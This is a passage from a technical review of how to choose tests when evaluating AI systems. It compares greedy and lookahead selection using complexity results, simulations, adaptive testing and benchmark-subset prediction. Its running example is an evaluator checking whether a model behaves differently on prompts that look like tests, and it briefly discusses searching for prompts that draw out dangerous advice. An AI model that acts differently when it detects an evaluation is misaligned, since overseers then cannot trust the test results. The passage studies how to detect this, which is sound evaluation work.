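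Krause and Guestrin use this to find the best policy when the total value is a sum of separate values, one for how well the evaluator knows each quantity. With n quantities, d possible values for each and a budget of B, the number of these separate values that the planner must calculate is

d³ · B² · (n³/6 + O(n²))

where O(n²) stands for terms that grow no faster than n². For the 40 versions, with two possible results each and a budget of 20 tests, the main term is about 34 million. A general method would have to deal with the 1.4 × 10¹⁷ records counted above. If the evaluator has to test the versions in order and assess each one using only the results so far, B² becomes B. The best fixed set takes (n³/6 + O(n²)) · B calculations, each of which averages over possible results. Similar methods work for branching structures with only a few end points.

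The problem becomes much harder with slightly more complicated structures. Krause and Guestrin prove results about decision value for three of them. In a *naive Bayes* model, the evaluation results are independent given a single hidden quantity, as in item response theory with one ability. A *polytree* is a network of dependencies that has no loops even if one ignores the direction of the arrows. The third structure is two chains that depend on each other.

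| Structure | Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Calculate the value of a given set of tests | #P-complete |
| Naive Bayes | Decide whether any set within the budget reaches a given value | PP-hard |
| Naive Bayes | Find the best policy | PP-hard |
| Polytree | Decide whether any set within the budget reaches a given value | NP^PP-complete |
| Polytree | Find the best policy | NP^PP-hard |
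| Two dependent chains | Decide whether any set within the budget reaches a given value | NP^PP-complete |

The classes correspond to questions about logical formulas. A typical #P problem is to count the assignments that make a formula true, and a typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all assignments do. A typical NP^PP problem is to decide whether some of the variables can be set so that most assignments of the others make the formula true. Computer scientists believe that NP^PP-complete problems are significantly harder than NP-complete ones. Krause and Guestrin also prove that, in the naive Bayes case, no efficient method can approximate the value of a set within any factor unless P = NP.

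These are worst-case results. Their proofs use models built for the purpose, such as one in which the value of a set of tests equals the number of ways to satisfy a formula. The results don't rule out an exact plan for a small or well-structured problem. They also affect the planner more than an evaluator who adapts greedily. The planner must average over every combination of results from a set of tests, while the greedy evaluator needs only the value of one more test given the results so far, which is easy to calculate in a naive Bayes model.

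The gains over greedy selection were modest where Krause and Guestrin could compute exact plans. One experiment chose the most informative times of day to read a temperature sensor, out of 24. With fewer than about 12 readings, the optimal methods reduced expected uncertainty by several percent more than greedy selection did. With many readings, the greedy set was almost identical to the best fixed set. Another experiment tried to locate the boundaries of certain regions in DNA by asking an expert about individual positions. After six questions, the optimal method's classification error was 25% lower than greedy selection's.

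### Experiments in which every first step has zero gain

*Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) reports four simulated environments with the same property as the two-run example. In each, the experimenter takes actions, observes the results, and tries to tell which of two models describes the environment. The next result depends on a hidden state, which depends on the earlier actions and observations.

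Murjani and Patel first prove that the wrong testing routine can make any amount of data useless. If both models assign the same probability to every result the routine could produce, no result changes the odds between them. In the two-run example, an evaluator who only ever used test-like prompts could collect a thousand results and still have even odds on D. Even a routine that reaches every hidden state can fail this way. In one of the environments, a simple maze, the routine reaches all the states that matter but never includes the action that would expose the difference between the models.

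They then compare two ways of designing an experiment, which here means a sequence of actions fixed in advance. The greedy method adds one action at a time, choosing the one with the highest expected information gain and breaking ties by their order in the list of actions. The exhaustive method compares all sequences of the required length. In all four environments, the expected gain of every first action is zero, so the greedy method's first choice depends only on the tie-break. Murjani and Patel therefore ran it twice, once with the list in its original order and once with it reversed.

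The table gives the probability that each method's experiment produces a history that is more probable under one model than the other, and so shifts the odds between them. Two of the environments are variants of the multi-armed bandit (MAB), a standard problem about choosing between slot machines.

| Environment | Exhaustive | Greedy, original order | Greedy, reversed order | Actions in the sequence |
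|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat MAB | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Rotating Maze | 100% | 0% | 100% | 4 |
| Rotating MAB | 75% | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| T-maze | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2 |

Murjani and Patel count the greedy method as successful in two of the four environments, and they attribute its success in Rotating Maze to the tie-break alone. In the T-maze, the tie-break does no harm because either first action leads to a position where the next action is informative. The greedy method clearly fails in Cheat MAB, where the experimenter has to use two particular machines in the right order and neither provides any information alone. The exhaustive method finds this sequence without any hint.

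The experiments show that greedy design can fail completely, but not how often it would do so in practice. The first action has zero gain because the two models in each pair make identical predictions about it. If their predictions differed at the first step, that action would have some gain, which the greedy method could use. When Murjani and Patel collected more data in these small environments, designed experiments did no better than random actions, because a random sequence of two to four steps is often the right one.

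### How often greedy selection picks the wrong first test

Greedy selection can also do worse than planning when every test is informative from the start. Nelson and colleagues study a guessing game in which the player identifies one of several equally likely items by asking yes-or-no questions from a fixed list. This is the same problem as identifying a capability profile with noise-free pass-or-fail tests.

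One of their examples has eight profiles. A system with any of profiles 1 to 4 would pass test A, one with any of 6 to 8 would pass test B, and one with any of 1 to 3 would pass test C. Each of the other tests picks out a single profile. Test A splits the profiles evenly and provides 1 bit of information, so the greedy evaluator runs it first. But either result leaves four profiles that the remaining tests can split only 3–1. Test B provides slightly less information, 0.95 bits, but if the system fails it, five profiles remain and test C splits them 3–2. Identifying the profile takes an average of 3.25 tests when starting with A and 3.125 when starting with B.

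The greedy evaluator therefore needs 4% more tests. Anyone who knew the profile could predict every test result, so information gain has diminishing returns here. Diminishing returns rule out a failure as severe as the one with X and Y.

The loss from greedy selection can be larger when tests tie. In a second example, with ten profiles, three tests each split the profiles 2–8 and so provide exactly the same information, which gives a greedy evaluator no basis for choosing among them. An evaluator who starts with either of two of these tests and continues optimally needs 4.2 tests on average. Starting with the third takes 4.7, about 12% more, because it leaves only tests that pick out one profile at a time.

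Nelson and colleagues prove that greedy selection always picks a best first test either when there are fewer than eight profiles or when at most two of the available tests eliminate at least two profiles whatever the result. Greedy selection is also optimal if the evaluator can split the remaining profiles in any way, because an even or nearly even split is then always available at the next step.

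For larger problems, Nelson and colleagues simulated about a million random games with up to 18 items. Greedy selection picked a suboptimal first question in up to 10% of them. It did worst when there were many items, when the questions were correlated, and when some questions applied to many items and others to few. It did better when there were many questions to choose from. They expect more failures with, say, 100 items, but could not check this because each extra item roughly doubles the time needed to find the best plan. The 10% figure doesn't measure how many extra questions the player needs after a suboptimal first question. In the eight-profile example, the difference was an eighth of a question.

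Real sets of evaluations often have the features that caused trouble in these simulations. Many benchmarks measure related skills, and some separate a few very capable systems from the rest while others divide systems more evenly.

### Choosing tests in pairs

A defender of greedy selection can reply that the evaluator in the two-run example can find the best plan without dynamic programming, by scoring pairs of tests instead of single tests. X and Y together score 1 bit and two questionnaires score 0.06, so greedy selection among pairs chooses X and Y immediately.

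Scoring pairs of tests works well when the important combinations involve only two tests. With 100 candidates there are 4,950 pairs to score, which is often feasible. The evaluator can also choose the second test based on the result of the first, which is the same as looking two steps ahead. In the eight-profile example, this is enough to identify B as the better first test, since starting with B provides 1.91 bits over two steps, compared with 1.81 for A.

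The reply fails when the smallest informative combination is larger than a pair. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the model's reaction to test-like prompts depends on language, that is, whether it reacts in exactly one of English and Chinese. This takes four runs, one with each kind of prompt in each language. If the four outcomes are independent fair coin tosses, knowing any three leaves the probability at one half, and the fourth determines the answer. Every run, pair and group of three therefore has an expected gain of zero. An evaluator who chooses in pairs would again prefer the questionnaires, if any covered this question. Scoring groups of four would work, but 100 candidate tests contain about 3.9 million such groups.

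Murjani and Patel tested this limit in simulated corridors, where the informative action comes at the end of a path. An experimenter who looked ahead fewer steps than the path's length found nothing, while one who looked ahead exactly that many found the right experiment. The benefit of planning over random actions also grew with the path's length. With a two-step path and five attempts, the planned experiment shifted the odds between the models by an average factor of about 1,000, compared with about 30 for random actions. With eight steps, the factor was still about 1,000 for the planned experiment but about 1.15 for random actions. A simple heuristic, standard in software for learning such models, closed much of this gap, though the planned experiment was still about eight times as likely to produce a result that could separate the models.

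An evaluator may be able to find out in advance how much lookahead a problem needs. Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that finds the length of the shortest informative sequence in time proportional to the number of combinations of the two models' hidden states. The algorithm requires a complete description of both candidate models, which an evaluator rarely has for an AI system. Finding the experiment itself by exhaustive search still takes computation that grows exponentially with that length, so longer sequences usually require approximate planners.

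## Methods that approximate a full plan and what they gained

The exact recursion scores each test by its immediate gain plus V, the value of everything the evaluator could do afterwards. V takes the most computation, so approximate planners keep the same sum but replace V with an estimate that is faster to compute.

### Fitting a formula for the value of later tests

*Approximate dynamic programming* fits a simple formula for V to simulated runs. Huan and Marzouk do this in four steps.

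1. Simulate many runs. Each run starts with a "true" θ drawn from the current belief, chooses tests at random, and records the belief after every result.
2. For each belief recorded just before the last test, calculate the value of the best choice. Then fit a formula to these values, such as a quadratic in the belief's mean and the logarithm of its variance.
3. Use that formula as V to do the same for the test before, and continue back to the start.
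4. Simulate new runs with the resulting policy and fit the formulas again, so that they are accurate for the beliefs that a good policy leads to.

The computation grows in proportion to the number of tests instead of exponentially. However, errors in one formula carry over to the formulas for earlier tests and can grow exponentially as they do. The fourth step can also matter a lot. In a problem with four tests and deliberately bad initial runs, one round of refitting raised the average score from −1.20 under the first policy to 0.65.

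Huan and Marzouk compared the method with greedy selection on a problem in which a vehicle moves along a line and takes two readings to locate the source of a chemical leak. The vehicle starts at position 5.5, and the source is probably within four units of zero. The air is still for the first reading, but wind carries the plume ten units to the right before the second. The score is the information gained, in nats, minus 0.1 for each reading and 0.1 times the square of each distance moved.

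The greedy vehicle usually moves left towards the plume for its first reading, then has to turn round and chase it. The planner usually moves the vehicle right straight away, which makes the first reading less informative but puts the vehicle in a better position for the second. Moving right early also saves money, because covering three units costs 0.9 in one move but 0.45 in two equal moves.

Over 1,000 simulated runs, the planner scored an average of 0.15 ± 0.02 (standard error) and greedy selection scored 0.07 ± 0.02. The planner's score is about twice as high partly because both scores include the same fixed deduction of 0.2 for the two readings. Without the deduction, the scores are 0.35 and 0.27, a difference of about 30%. Most of this advantage didn't require adapting, because the wind is known in advance and a fixed pair of moves could also take it into account.

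In another of Huan and Marzouk's problems, planning a policy has no advantage over a fixed set. Each reading equals θ times a setting that the experimenter chooses, plus noise of constant size. The settings alone determine how much the uncertainty falls, so no result can change which setting is best next. Greedy selection does equally well if the only aim is information, since the strongest setting is always the best choice. Huan and Marzouk had to add a penalty to the score to make this problem a demanding test of their method.

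### Planning a fixed set and running one test from it

A fixed set of tests is easier to plan than a policy because it has no branches. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2019) use this as a shortcut in *BINOCULARS for Efficient, Nonmyopic Sequential Experimental Design*. An evaluator with a budget for ten tests would find the best fixed set of ten, run one of them, update the belief, then find the best fixed set of nine, and so on. Each choice of test therefore still depends on all the results so far.

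Choosing runs as a set solves the two-run example, in which neither run alone shows whether a model reacts to test-like prompts. The best set of two is X and Y, so the evaluator runs one and then the other.

The value of the best fixed set is a lower bound on the value of the best policy. Suppose the evaluator runs test x first and sees result y. Let Q(S | y) be the expected value of then running a set of tests S, and let V(y) be the value of continuing with the best policy. Then

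max over S of E[Q(S | y)] ≤ E[max over S of Q(S | y)] ≤ E[V(y)]

On the left, the evaluator chooses the remaining tests before seeing y. In the middle, the evaluator chooses them all at once after seeing y, and on the right, the evaluator chooses again after every result. An evaluator with more freedom can always ignore the extra results, so the expected value can't fall from left to right. The immediate gain from x is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't affect the order.

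The bound can be far too low when most of the value comes from adapting later tests to earlier results. Suppose a system has a weakness in one of ten areas, and the evaluator can run two tests to demonstrate it. A screening test identifies the area, and a detailed test demonstrates the weakness if it is run in the right area. Running the screening test first and then a detailed test in the area it identifies always succeeds. But if both tests must be fixed in advance, a screening test and a detailed test have only a 10% chance of success, compared with 20% for two detailed tests. The BINOCULARS rule would therefore start with a detailed test and succeed 20% of the time.

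Jiang and colleagues tested the method on *Bayesian optimisation*, where the aim is to find the input that maximises an unknown function in a limited number of trials. An evaluator has a similar problem when looking for the prompt and settings that bring out a system's best performance. The greedy rule picks the input with the largest expected improvement over the best output so far. They scored each search by the fraction of the gap it closed between the best starting value and the true maximum.

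| Functions | Repeats | Greedy | BINOCULARS | Tests planned ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine hard artificial functions | 100 | 0.555 | 0.635 | 12 |
| All 31 artificial functions | 30 | 0.842 | 0.861 | 3 |
| Seven real problems | 50 | 0.779 | 0.831 | 6 |

Each row gives the highest-scoring version of BINOCULARS, which makes the method look slightly better than it would if an evaluator had to choose the number of steps beforehand. The nine hard functions are also a selected group, which Jiang and colleagues picked because greedy selection had scored below 0.9 on each in the run with all 31. On the other 22, both rules average about 0.97, so planning added almost nothing. More than half of the improvement on the seven real problems comes from one, tuning a type of classifier, where the score rose from 0.738 to 0.937.

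The method also did well at estimating a weighted average of a function over all its inputs, which resembles estimating a system's average success rate across many kinds of task. Over eight functions with 100 repeats each, planning two tests ahead reduced the median error from 6.8% to 3.7%.

More elaborate planners, which simulate the evaluator's later choices, did no better on the seven real problems. They scored between 0.822 and 0.836 and took far longer to choose each test.

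In both tasks, the planner at first did worse than greedy selection. On the hard functions, it caught up after about 20% of the budget. An evaluator who might lose most of the budget early therefore has a reason to prefer the greedy rule. Planning further ahead didn't always help. On the real problems, the score fell from 0.831 to 0.806 when the horizon rose from six tests to eight.

### Finding as many failures as possible

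An evaluator may want to find as many failures as possible, such as prompts that lead a model to give dangerous advice. This is an example of *active search*, which Jiang and colleagues describe as a special case of Bayesian optimisation where the rewards add up. Each test scores 1 if it finds a failure and 0 if it doesn't.

Let p(x) be the probability that prompt x produces a failure. With b tests left, the optimal policy chooses the prompt that maximises

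p(x) + E[V(updated belief, b − 1)]

With one test left, this is the prompt most likely to produce a failure. Earlier, the second term favours prompts whose results would help find other failures. The greedy evaluator ignores this term and always tries the prompt most likely to produce a failure.

An efficient approximation assumes that, after seeing the result of x, the evaluator will choose all the remaining prompts at once. This is the middle expression in the inequality above. It would normally require finding the best fixed set for every candidate and every possible result, but active search makes this easy. The expected number of failures in a fixed set is the sum of the prompts' probabilities, even if the results are correlated. The best set is therefore the b − 1 prompts with the highest probabilities, and the score of x is

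p(x) + E[sum of the b − 1 highest remaining probabilities after the result of x]

Suppose an evaluator can run 20 tests and has two kinds of prompt to choose from. The first is a large set of unrelated prompts, each with a 30% chance of producing a failure. The second is a family of 20 similar prompts, with a 10% chance that all of them produce failures and a 90% chance that none do. The greedy evaluator tries only unrelated prompts and finds six failures on average.

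The approximation gives an unrelated prompt a score of 0.3 + 19 × 0.3 = 6. A prompt from the family has a 10% chance of leading to failures in all 20 tests and a 90% chance of leaving the evaluator with 19 tests for unrelated prompts. Its score is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 19 × 0.3 = 7.13. The evaluator therefore tries the family first and expects to find 19% more failures than the greedy evaluator does.

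When the evaluator looks two tests ahead, the family scores 0.47 and an unrelated prompt scores 0.6. The family becomes the better first choice only when the evaluator looks at least four tests ahead.

The advantage depends entirely on failures occurring in groups. If the result for one prompt gives no information about any other, the best policy is to try the most promising prompts, so the greedy evaluator finds as many failures as any planner could. The same score would also solve the screening example, because it lets the evaluator choose the detailed test after seeing which area the screening test identifies.

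### Policies trained in advance by simulation

The evaluator can also do most of the computation before testing begins. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* trains a neural network that takes the record of tests and results so far and gives the next test. Each round of training simulates about 1,000 complete runs, each with a different true θ drawn from the initial belief. A second network learns to predict the total reward that will follow each choice, and the first network is then adjusted towards choices with higher predicted rewards. This is a *policy-gradient* method because it follows the slope of the expected reward with respect to the first network's parameters.

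On the problem where readings are proportional to θ, the trained policy and approximate dynamic programming both scored 0.775, close to the exact optimum of 0.783. Training took 24 seconds for the policy and 837 seconds for approximate dynamic programming. Choosing the tests for 10,000 two-reading runs took 4 seconds with the trained policy and nearly seven hours with approximate dynamic programming, which has to solve a new optimisation problem before every test.

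The paper then compares the trained policy with greedy selection on two-dimensional versions of the chemical leak. Each figure in the table is an average over 10,000 simulated runs, with a standard error of at most 0.016.

| Setting | Readings | Greedy | Best fixed set | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak starts after the first reading | 2 | 0.552 | Not compared | 0.615 |
| Strengthening wind, free movement | 2 | 1.178 | 1.264 | 1.344 |
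| Strengthening wind, costly movement | 4 | 3.057 | 2.856 | 3.435 |

The trained policy beat greedy selection by 11% to 14%. In the first setting, the first reading provides no information because there is nothing to detect yet, so the greedy vehicle stays in the centre to avoid the penalty for moving. The trained policy accepts the penalty and moves towards a corner, where the second reading will be most informative.

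Planning still helps in the second setting, where movement carries no penalty, because the vehicle can only go a short distance between readings. A greedy first move to the most informative place leaves it too far from the best place for the second reading. Even the best fixed set beats greedy selection here. In the third setting, which has four readings and two more unknown quantities, the fixed set does worst because it cannot respond to earlier results.

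Individual runs varied widely around these averages. In the first setting, the trained policy produced more very good runs than greedy selection but also more very bad ones. An evaluator who will spend the budget only once could easily get one of the bad runs.

Training requires a measure of information that a computer can calculate for a very large number of simulated runs. *Deep adaptive design*, another way to train policies in advance, uses a measure that avoids calculating the full belief. Asano (2022), in *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning*, sets out how it works. The computer draws a true value θ₀ and simulates a record of results, y. It then draws L alternative values, θ₁ to θ_L, from the initial belief and calculates

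ln [ p(y | θ₀) / ( (p(y | θ₀) + p(y | θ₁) + … + p(y | θ_L)) / (L + 1) ) ]

This number is large when the results are much more probable under the true value than under the alternatives. Its average over many simulated runs is a lower bound on the policy's expected information gain. The numerator is also one of the terms summed in the denominator, so the number can never exceed ln(L + 1). To train a policy that should provide 10 bits of information, the evaluator therefore needs at least 1,023 alternatives. Asano builds on this approach by using reinforcement learning to also account for the cost of each experiment.

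### Adaptive tests for people

Tests for people are the closest comparison to an AI evaluation made up of questions. In *Deep Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Li, Gibbons and Ročková (2026) trained a policy to choose questions in tests that measure several abilities at once. The test ends when the variance of the belief about each priority ability has fallen from 1 to 0.16. The policy receives a reward of −1 for each extra question, so it maximises its total reward by making the test as short as possible.

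The method, *deep Q-learning*, trains a network to predict the total future reward from asking each remaining question now and choosing well afterwards. The policy then selects the question with the highest prediction. Training used 80,000 simulated tests and took about 30 hours, after which choosing a question took less than a tenth of a second.

In Li and colleagues' simulation with 150 questions and 500 test-takers, the trained policy needed 21.5 questions on average, while greedy information gain needed 23.2, about 8% more. They also used the recorded answers of 730 people to a 57-question test of cognitive ability, where the trained policy needed 11.2 questions and greedy information gain needed 12.6.

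The choice of greedy rule mattered more than looking ahead. In the simulation, three one-step rules other than greedy information gain needed between 25.7 and 34.0 questions. Switching from the worst of these to greedy information gain saved almost 11 questions, and switching from there to the trained policy saved less than two more.

Some of that last saving may not come from looking ahead either. Li and colleagues adjusted all the rules to focus on the same priority abilities, but only the trained policy was directly optimised for the stopping rule. Information gain can favour a question that provides more information overall but does less to bring the largest remaining variance below 0.16.

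In the simulation, the trained policy's estimates were less accurate than those of greedy information gain after 10 questions, more accurate after 20, and about equally accurate after 50. On the real answers, each method's estimates after 20 questions had a correlation of 0.959 with the estimates from the full test.

Li and colleagues point out that one-step rules tend to select the most discriminating questions first, although researchers recommend saving them for later. Chang and Ying (1999) turned this advice into a simple procedure called *a-stratified testing*. The tester divides the question bank into groups by discrimination, a, and starts with the least discriminating group. Within each group, the tester picks the question whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of ability. As the estimate improves, the tester moves to more discriminating groups.

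The formula for Fisher information, a²p(1 − p), shows why this can help. If a question's difficulty matches the test-taker's true ability, a question with a = 2 provides 1 unit of information and one with a = 1 provides 0.25. But if the difficulty is off by two units, the more discriminating question provides only 0.07 and the other 0.10. A highly discriminating question is therefore easy to waste at the start, when the tester knows little about the right difficulty.

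The order of the questions matters only because the tester can choose a better difficulty later. A tester who will ask every question in the bank gains nothing by saving the best ones. Greedy information gain already avoids part of the waste because it doesn't rely on a single estimate of ability. Stratification also keeps exams from using the same few questions so often that they leak, a benefit unrelated to lookahead.

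### When planning ahead helped

In the chemical-leak problems, planning helped because each choice restricted the next one or changed its cost, and because conditions changed predictably. AI evaluations share the first feature if one test leaves behind equipment or trained staff that another can use. Most lists of exam questions don't, because asking one question rarely affects the cost of asking another. Where choices didn't affect later costs, the gains from planning depended on how much room for improvement greedy selection left and how long testing continued.

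Most of these comparisons also gave the planner a reliable model. The chemical-leak policies were tested in the same kind of simulation that produced them. The cognitive test was closer to a real trial, because Li and colleagues trained the policy on simulated people and tested it on real answers from 730 people. But they had estimated the properties of the questions from those same people.

Training is easier to justify when many people take the same test. Training once, which took 30 hours in the simulation study, would save about 1,000 questions across 730 people, at 1.4 questions per person. An evaluator who tests one AI system once would save only one or two questions, so the same training would be worthwhile only if each question were expensive.

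## The case that the target matters more than lookahead

Switching to a better one-step rule shortened Li and colleagues' adaptive tests far more than looking ahead did. Defenders of the third position generalise from cases like this and argue that evaluators should first decide what they want to learn and how to count errors, because a more thorough search usually doesn't make up for targeting the wrong quantity.

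Smola's *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) provides the most detailed evidence. He studies which few benchmarks an evaluator should run to predict a model's scores on the rest. In an earlier version of the paper, he recommended choosing benchmarks by mutual information, but he withdraws that recommendation in the current version, which compares more methods on more data.

### Predicting many scores from a few

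Smola uses tables of scores with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the columns are strongly correlated. One table holds the scores of 5,452 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and two underlying dimensions account for 90% of its variation. An evaluator might therefore run a new model on five subjects and predict its scores on the other 52.

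The prediction takes three steps.

1. Rescale each column so that the models already tested have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Estimate the correlation rᵢⱼ between every pair of benchmarks i and j.
3. Treat the new model's scores as a draw from a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution with those correlations, and predict each missing score by its expected value given the observed ones.

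If the evaluator has run only benchmark i, the prediction for benchmark j is rᵢⱼ times the score on i. If the correlation is 0.9, a model one standard deviation above average on i should be 0.9 standard deviations above average on j. With several observed scores, the prediction is a linear regression on all of them.

Smola measures accuracy on models that he held out when estimating the correlations:

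R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared actual scores)

Both sums are in rescaled units and cover only benchmarks that the evaluator did not run. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than guessing the earlier models' average. Every selection method uses the same predictor, so differences in R² come from the choice of benchmarks.

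### Four quantities to maximise

Smola compares four greedy methods that use the same estimated correlations and differ only in the quantity they maximise. Let A be the set of benchmarks selected so far, and let v(j | A) be the share of benchmark j's variance that a regression on A leaves unexplained.

An evaluator who maximises *entropy* chooses the benchmarks whose scores are together most uncertain beforehand. The next pick is the benchmark with the largest v(j | A), the one that the earlier picks predict worst. This is the same as maximising expected information gain when θ is the full list of scores.

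An evaluator who maximises *mutual information* wants the selected scores to be as informative as possible about the unselected ones. The next pick is the benchmark with the largest value of

½ log₂ [ v(j | A) / v(j | all other unselected benchmarks) ]

This favours a benchmark that the earlier picks predict badly and the remaining benchmarks predict well.

*Explained variance* adds up what the selected set explains about each of the N benchmarks:

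F_EV(A) = Σⱼ [1 − v(j | A)]

*Facility location* gives each benchmark credit only for its correlation with its best single proxy in the set, and counts negative correlations as zero:

F_FL(A) = Σⱼ max over i in A of max(rᵢⱼ, 0)

The name comes from the problem of opening a few facilities so that every customer is close to one. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, had already used this quantity to select benchmarks, and Smola adopted their version.

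Smola calls explained variance and facility location *coverage* objectives because they reward a set for how well it predicts every benchmark. Explained variance follows directly from the measure of accuracy. If the estimated correlations were exact and the evaluator selected k benchmarks, then

R² = (F_EV − k) / (N − k)

Entropy and mutual information depend instead on the factor by which uncertainty shrinks. Under these measures, cutting an unexplained share from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as cutting one from 1 to 0.5, although the second cut removes fifty times as much squared error.

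Smola illustrates the difference with a toy suite of seven benchmarks. Three are near-duplicate chemistry subjects. Two others correlate weakly with chemistry, and a sixth is a slightly noisy average of those two. The seventh is an outlier that correlates with none of the others. The table gives illustrative numbers for the first pick, based on a correlation of 0.95 between any two chemistry subjects, 0.7 between the average and each of its parts, and zero between the parts. The weak correlations are left out.

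| Benchmark | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemistry subject | 2.90 | 2.81 | 1.87 |
| The noisy average | 2.40 | 1.98 | 2.82 |
| Either part of the average | 1.70 | 1.49 | 2.34 |
| The outlier | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

An evaluator using either coverage objective first picks one of the three chemistry subjects, which stands in for the other two, and then adds the average, which stands in for its parts.

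Under entropy, all seven benchmarks tie at first because nothing yet explains any of them. Smola breaks ties by explained variance, so the evaluator starts with chemistry here too. Chemistry then explains a little of every other benchmark except the outlier, so the evaluator picks the outlier next, even though the outlier predicts none of the others. With the numbers above, R² after two picks is 0.36, compared with 0.56 for the coverage objectives.

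Under mutual information, the evaluator starts with the average because its two parts together explain 98% of its variance. The second and third picks are both chemistry subjects. The third is nearly a copy of the second, but it still gets credit because the remaining chemistry subject predicts it well.

### Results on eleven score tables

Smola built eleven score tables from public results. Besides MMLU, the main ones are MTEB, which covers 263 text-embedding models on 56 tasks, and MERGED, which pools scores for 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. Only 31% of the cells in MERGED contain a score. On a fourth table, BenchPress, too few models share scores to estimate the correlations well, and no method significantly beat random selection.

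For each table, Smola divided the models into ten groups in five different ways and held out each group in turn. All the methods use the same 50 splits. The table shows the average R² on the held-out models.

| Scores | Benchmarks run | Facility location | Explained variance | Entropy | Mutual information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.832 | 0.751 |
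| MMLU | 5 | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| MMLU | 10 | 0.945 | 0.946 | 0.936 | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| MTEB | 5 | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.746 | 0.767 | 0.744 |
| MERGED | 5 | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.503 | 0.465 | 0.563 |

With five MMLU subjects, facility location leaves 8.1% of the variance unexplained, mutual information 9.4% and random selection 11.0%. Choosing the right target therefore reduces squared error by about 14% compared with mutual information and 26% compared with random selection. Random selection does well on MMLU because almost any five subjects capture the two main dimensions. On MERGED, both information measures perform worse on average than random selection.

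Smola also counted significant differences over 32 combinations of table and number of benchmarks. Facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 of them and significantly better than entropy in 15, and it was never significantly worse than either. Explained variance was significantly better than facility location in six, but by at most 0.005. The 32 combinations are not independent, because some of the tables share models and benchmarks, and Smola did not correct for multiple comparisons.

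Greedy updating was still important. Ranking the MMLU subjects once by their average correlation with the others and taking the top five gives an R² of 0.875, below random selection, because the five are too similar to one another. Facility location instead selects professional psychology, miscellaneous, elementary mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra in all 50 splits. Professional psychology is the best proxy for 27 of the other subjects and miscellaneous for 21.

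Tie-breaking can distort such comparisons, as the withdrawn recommendation shows. Mutual information had seemed to beat entropy when the evaluator could run only a few benchmarks, but entropy's first pick is an exact tie, which rounding errors had broken. When Yao and colleagues reimplemented the earlier method, they found the same weakness, with an R² of about 0.61 for entropy's first MMLU subject. With Smola's tie-break, the R² is 0.860, and entropy beats mutual information in every split.

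To find out why the information measures do worse elsewhere, Smola drew random sets of five benchmarks and checked whether sets that scored higher on each objective also gave better predictions. On MMLU, the rank correlation with actual R² was 0.97 for explained variance and 0.81 for facility location, but 0.56 for entropy and 0.29 for mutual information. On MERGED, the correlation was about 0.3 for both coverage objectives and around zero for entropy and mutual information.

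The usual first pick under mutual information on MERGED was the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. According to the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks explain 95% of its variance. But on its own it predicts them with an R² of 0.170, compared with 0.533 for MMLU's astronomy subject.

### Choosing individual questions

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern when selecting individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. They collected 18 models' answers to about 61,000 questions from 35 benchmarks in five areas, such as coding and mathematics. They chose small sets of questions by how similar their text was, using earlier models' answers only to tune one setting. The error is the average percentage by which the score estimated from a set differs from a model's actual score in each area.

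With 80 questions, facility location had an error of 14.1%, compared with 21.3% for random selection. A version of entropy based on the same text had an error of 26.6%, and a version of mutual information had 31.3%. With 200 questions, the error for entropy fell to 15.9%, below the 17.4% for random selection, but facility location still had a lower error, 11.3%.

Picking the 80 hardest questions gave an error of 69.2%. Much of that error comes from how Yao and colleagues estimated a model's score. They used its plain average on the selected questions, which is bound to be too low when those questions are the hardest. An evaluator looking for the limits of a system's ability might still want those questions, which is another reason to choose the target first.

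### Costs and missing targets

The target also has to account for the number of questions in each subject. The 57 MMLU subjects contain 14,042 questions in total, with between 100 and 1,534 in each. Smola tried a budget of 1%, or about 140 questions, which is enough for only one of the smallest subjects. An evaluator who maximised facility location while accounting for subject size reached an R² of 0.836.

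An evaluator who ranked the subjects without considering cost, then went down the list until one fit the budget, reached only 0.373, while random selection averaged 0.707. The cost-blind evaluator scored so low because the first affordable subject was ranked for how well it complemented larger subjects, which the evaluator could not afford to run. Lookahead cannot explain the gap between 0.836 and 0.373, since the budget covered only one test.

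At slightly larger budgets of 2% to 5%, the even simpler rule of buying the cheapest subjects first did slightly better than cost-aware facility location, by up to 0.006. That advantage mostly disappeared when Smola added a fixed setup cost for each subject.

Predictions extend reliably only to benchmarks that the evaluator includes in the target. Smola tested this by leaving out one group of related benchmarks at a time, such as one type of task in MTEB. Five benchmarks chosen by facility location without considering the omitted group predicted it with an R² of 0.668, no better than random selection at 0.676. When the evaluator included the group in the target but still ran none of its benchmarks, R² rose to 0.707. Evaluators therefore can't assume that benchmarks chosen to predict general ability will also predict a specific dangerous capability. To include that capability in the target,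 they first need some earlier models' results on a test of it.

Smola also chose benchmarks using older models and predicted the scores of models released later. With five benchmarks from HELM Lite, a general language-model suite, R² was 0.718 for facility location and 0.509 for mutual information. Facility location also predicted better than mutual information on later models from two other collections. Each of these results comes from a single split by date.

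### How much better search could add

These comparisons would be weak evidence about lookahead if greedy selection had missed much better sets. Smola checked this by trying every set of three benchmarks (29,260 sets for MMLU). Averaged over the splits, greedy selection reached at least 97.7% of the best possible explained variance on each of the four main tables. For facility location, it reached at least 98.8%.

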